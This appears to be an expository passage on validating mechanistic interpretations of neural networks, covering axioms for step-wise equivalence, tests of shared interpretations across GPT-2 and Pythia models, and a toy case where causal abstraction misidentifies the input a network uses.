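*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that compare the intermediate values of a network with those of its explanation. It divides both into the same number of steps. For each step, the researcher supplies a translation α from the network's activations to the explanation's values, and a translation γ from those values back to activations. Each axiom allows a test to fail on at most a share ε of inputs.

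| Axiom | Test | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the explanation from the start through step i, and compare its value with the one that α reads from the network | Errors that build up over several steps |
| Component equivalence | Read the value before step i from the network, run only step i of the explanation, and compare with the value the network reaches | One faulty step |
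| Prefix replaceability | Run the explanation through step i, turn its value into activations with γ, and let the network finish | Accumulated errors that change the answer |
| Component replaceability | Replace only step i of the network in this way | A step that loses something the network needs later |

Palumbo and colleagues include both kinds of test because small errors in separate steps can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 3% of inputs, every step passes at ε = 3%, but the whole sequence may be wrong on 30% of inputs. With 40 steps, passing the separate tests doesn't rule out the sequence being wrong on every input. The true error could still be small, since the steps might fail on the same inputs, but measuring it requires testing the whole sequence.

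The sequence tests provide more information about the individual steps. If the explanation has the right value both before and after step i, then step i turned one right value into the other. Each value is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, so step i by itself is wrong on at most a share 2ε.

The two equivalence axioms could hold for an explanation that relies on a quantity the network stores but never uses, like the quotient in the digit-finding transformers. The replaceability axioms would probably fail for it, because translating the quotient back into activations preserves only the quotient. This erases the information the network does use, so its answer changes.

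According to Palumbo and colleagues, the best-known study of modular addition, by Nanda and colleagues, provided the kind of evidence required for the two component axioms but not for the two prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues tested all four axioms on the modular addition network and on a small transformer of their own, which decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In their explanation of this transformer, the early layers work out the clauses, and the later layers try different combinations of true and false for the variables. They present evidence that the explanations of both networks satisfy the axioms.

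The axioms still depend on the translations the researcher supplies. The explanation "add 1, then double" satisfies all four axioms for the network that doubles x and then adds 2, if α is the mapping that gave it a perfect IIA and γ is its reverse. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as a minimal set that may not be sufficient in every case, and this example suggests that they do not fix the order of operations.

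Researchers can estimate ε by counting failures on a random sample. The sample size they need depends mostly on how rare the failures are. Méloux and colleagues tested a false explanation of transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, so it failed less often on longer lists. Detecting the mistake reliably took about 2.5 interventions per number in the list, and the size of the transformer made little further difference. Someone who tests 30 interventions can therefore easily miss a mistake that affects one input in a thousand.

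### When two networks share an explanation

An explanation of one network might also hold for another, in which case researchers could study a small model and apply what they learned to a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask when two networks share an interpretation, without needing to know what that interpretation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

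This definition needs a chosen level of abstraction. Adders A and B share the interpretation "return the sum of the first three digits", which has no intermediate steps, but they don't share one that includes the sum of the first two digits. All networks with the same outputs are equivalent at the coarsest level, and any difference in weights separates them at the finest. Sun and Toneva use the word "interpretation" only for an algorithm at a stated level, because they found that a definition without a level has pathological consequences.

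Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They alter parts of a network that lie outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the original network's activations are closer to those of its altered copy or to those of the other network being compared. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if the altered copy is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the two networks are indistinguishable by this test.

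Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high scores with each other. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the test also detected broad similarities.

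Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing "Mary" after "John bought flowers for". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found similar circuits within each family and different ones between families. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion.

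That conclusion depends on having the right circuits, because altering a part that the network does use could change its interpretation. This is a concern because the circuits researchers find for this task in GPT-2 small vary a great deal with their methods. Using a linear comparison also determines in advance whether some networks count as the same. Two networks that store 2x and 3x would look the same, because one is a rescaled version of the other, while adders A and B would still look different, because neither is a relabelling of the other.

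### Two inputs that always agree

An explanation can pass every causal test over the inputs it covers and still identify the wrong input as the cause. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, so the only possible input pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). One hidden unit copies x₁, and the output copies that unit. A second hidden unit copies x₂, but nothing uses it.

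In one explanation, x₂ sets an intermediate variable, which sets the output. The mapping matches this variable to the first hidden unit, and the two have the same value in both possible cases. If an experimenter forces both to 0 or both to 1, the explanation and the network also give the same output. The explanation is therefore an exact causal abstraction, even though x₂ has no effect on the network's output. If the input (1, 0) occurred, the explanation would predict 0 and the network would return 1.

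People usually study a network's mechanism to predict what it will do in cases they haven't tested. The explanation's error therefore matters, although a defender of causal abstraction could reply that the explanation is right about every case it was meant to cover. Shapley values reveal the error because computing them at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) requires the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network's scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while scores calculated from the explanation would be the reverse.

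Another reply is that every explanation needs an assumption about which inputs will occur. For any explanation that holds on some tested inputs, one can design a network that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on a new one. This is true, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because x₁ causes the output even when only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

A more practical suggestion is to attach the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. Networks learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so an explanation with a limited range can be useful if it states that range. The condition prevents the wrong prediction for (1, 0), but the explanation still names an input that the network ignores.

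The wiring of this small network shows which input it uses, because no path leads from x₂ to the output. In a large network, both inputs would probably have paths to the output, so a researcher would have to change the signal from one while leaving the other alone. Even if every run started from (0, 0) or (1, 1), this change would give the later layers the same signals as (1, 0) or (0, 1). Finding out which input the network uses therefore requires testing the combinations that the explanation excluded.
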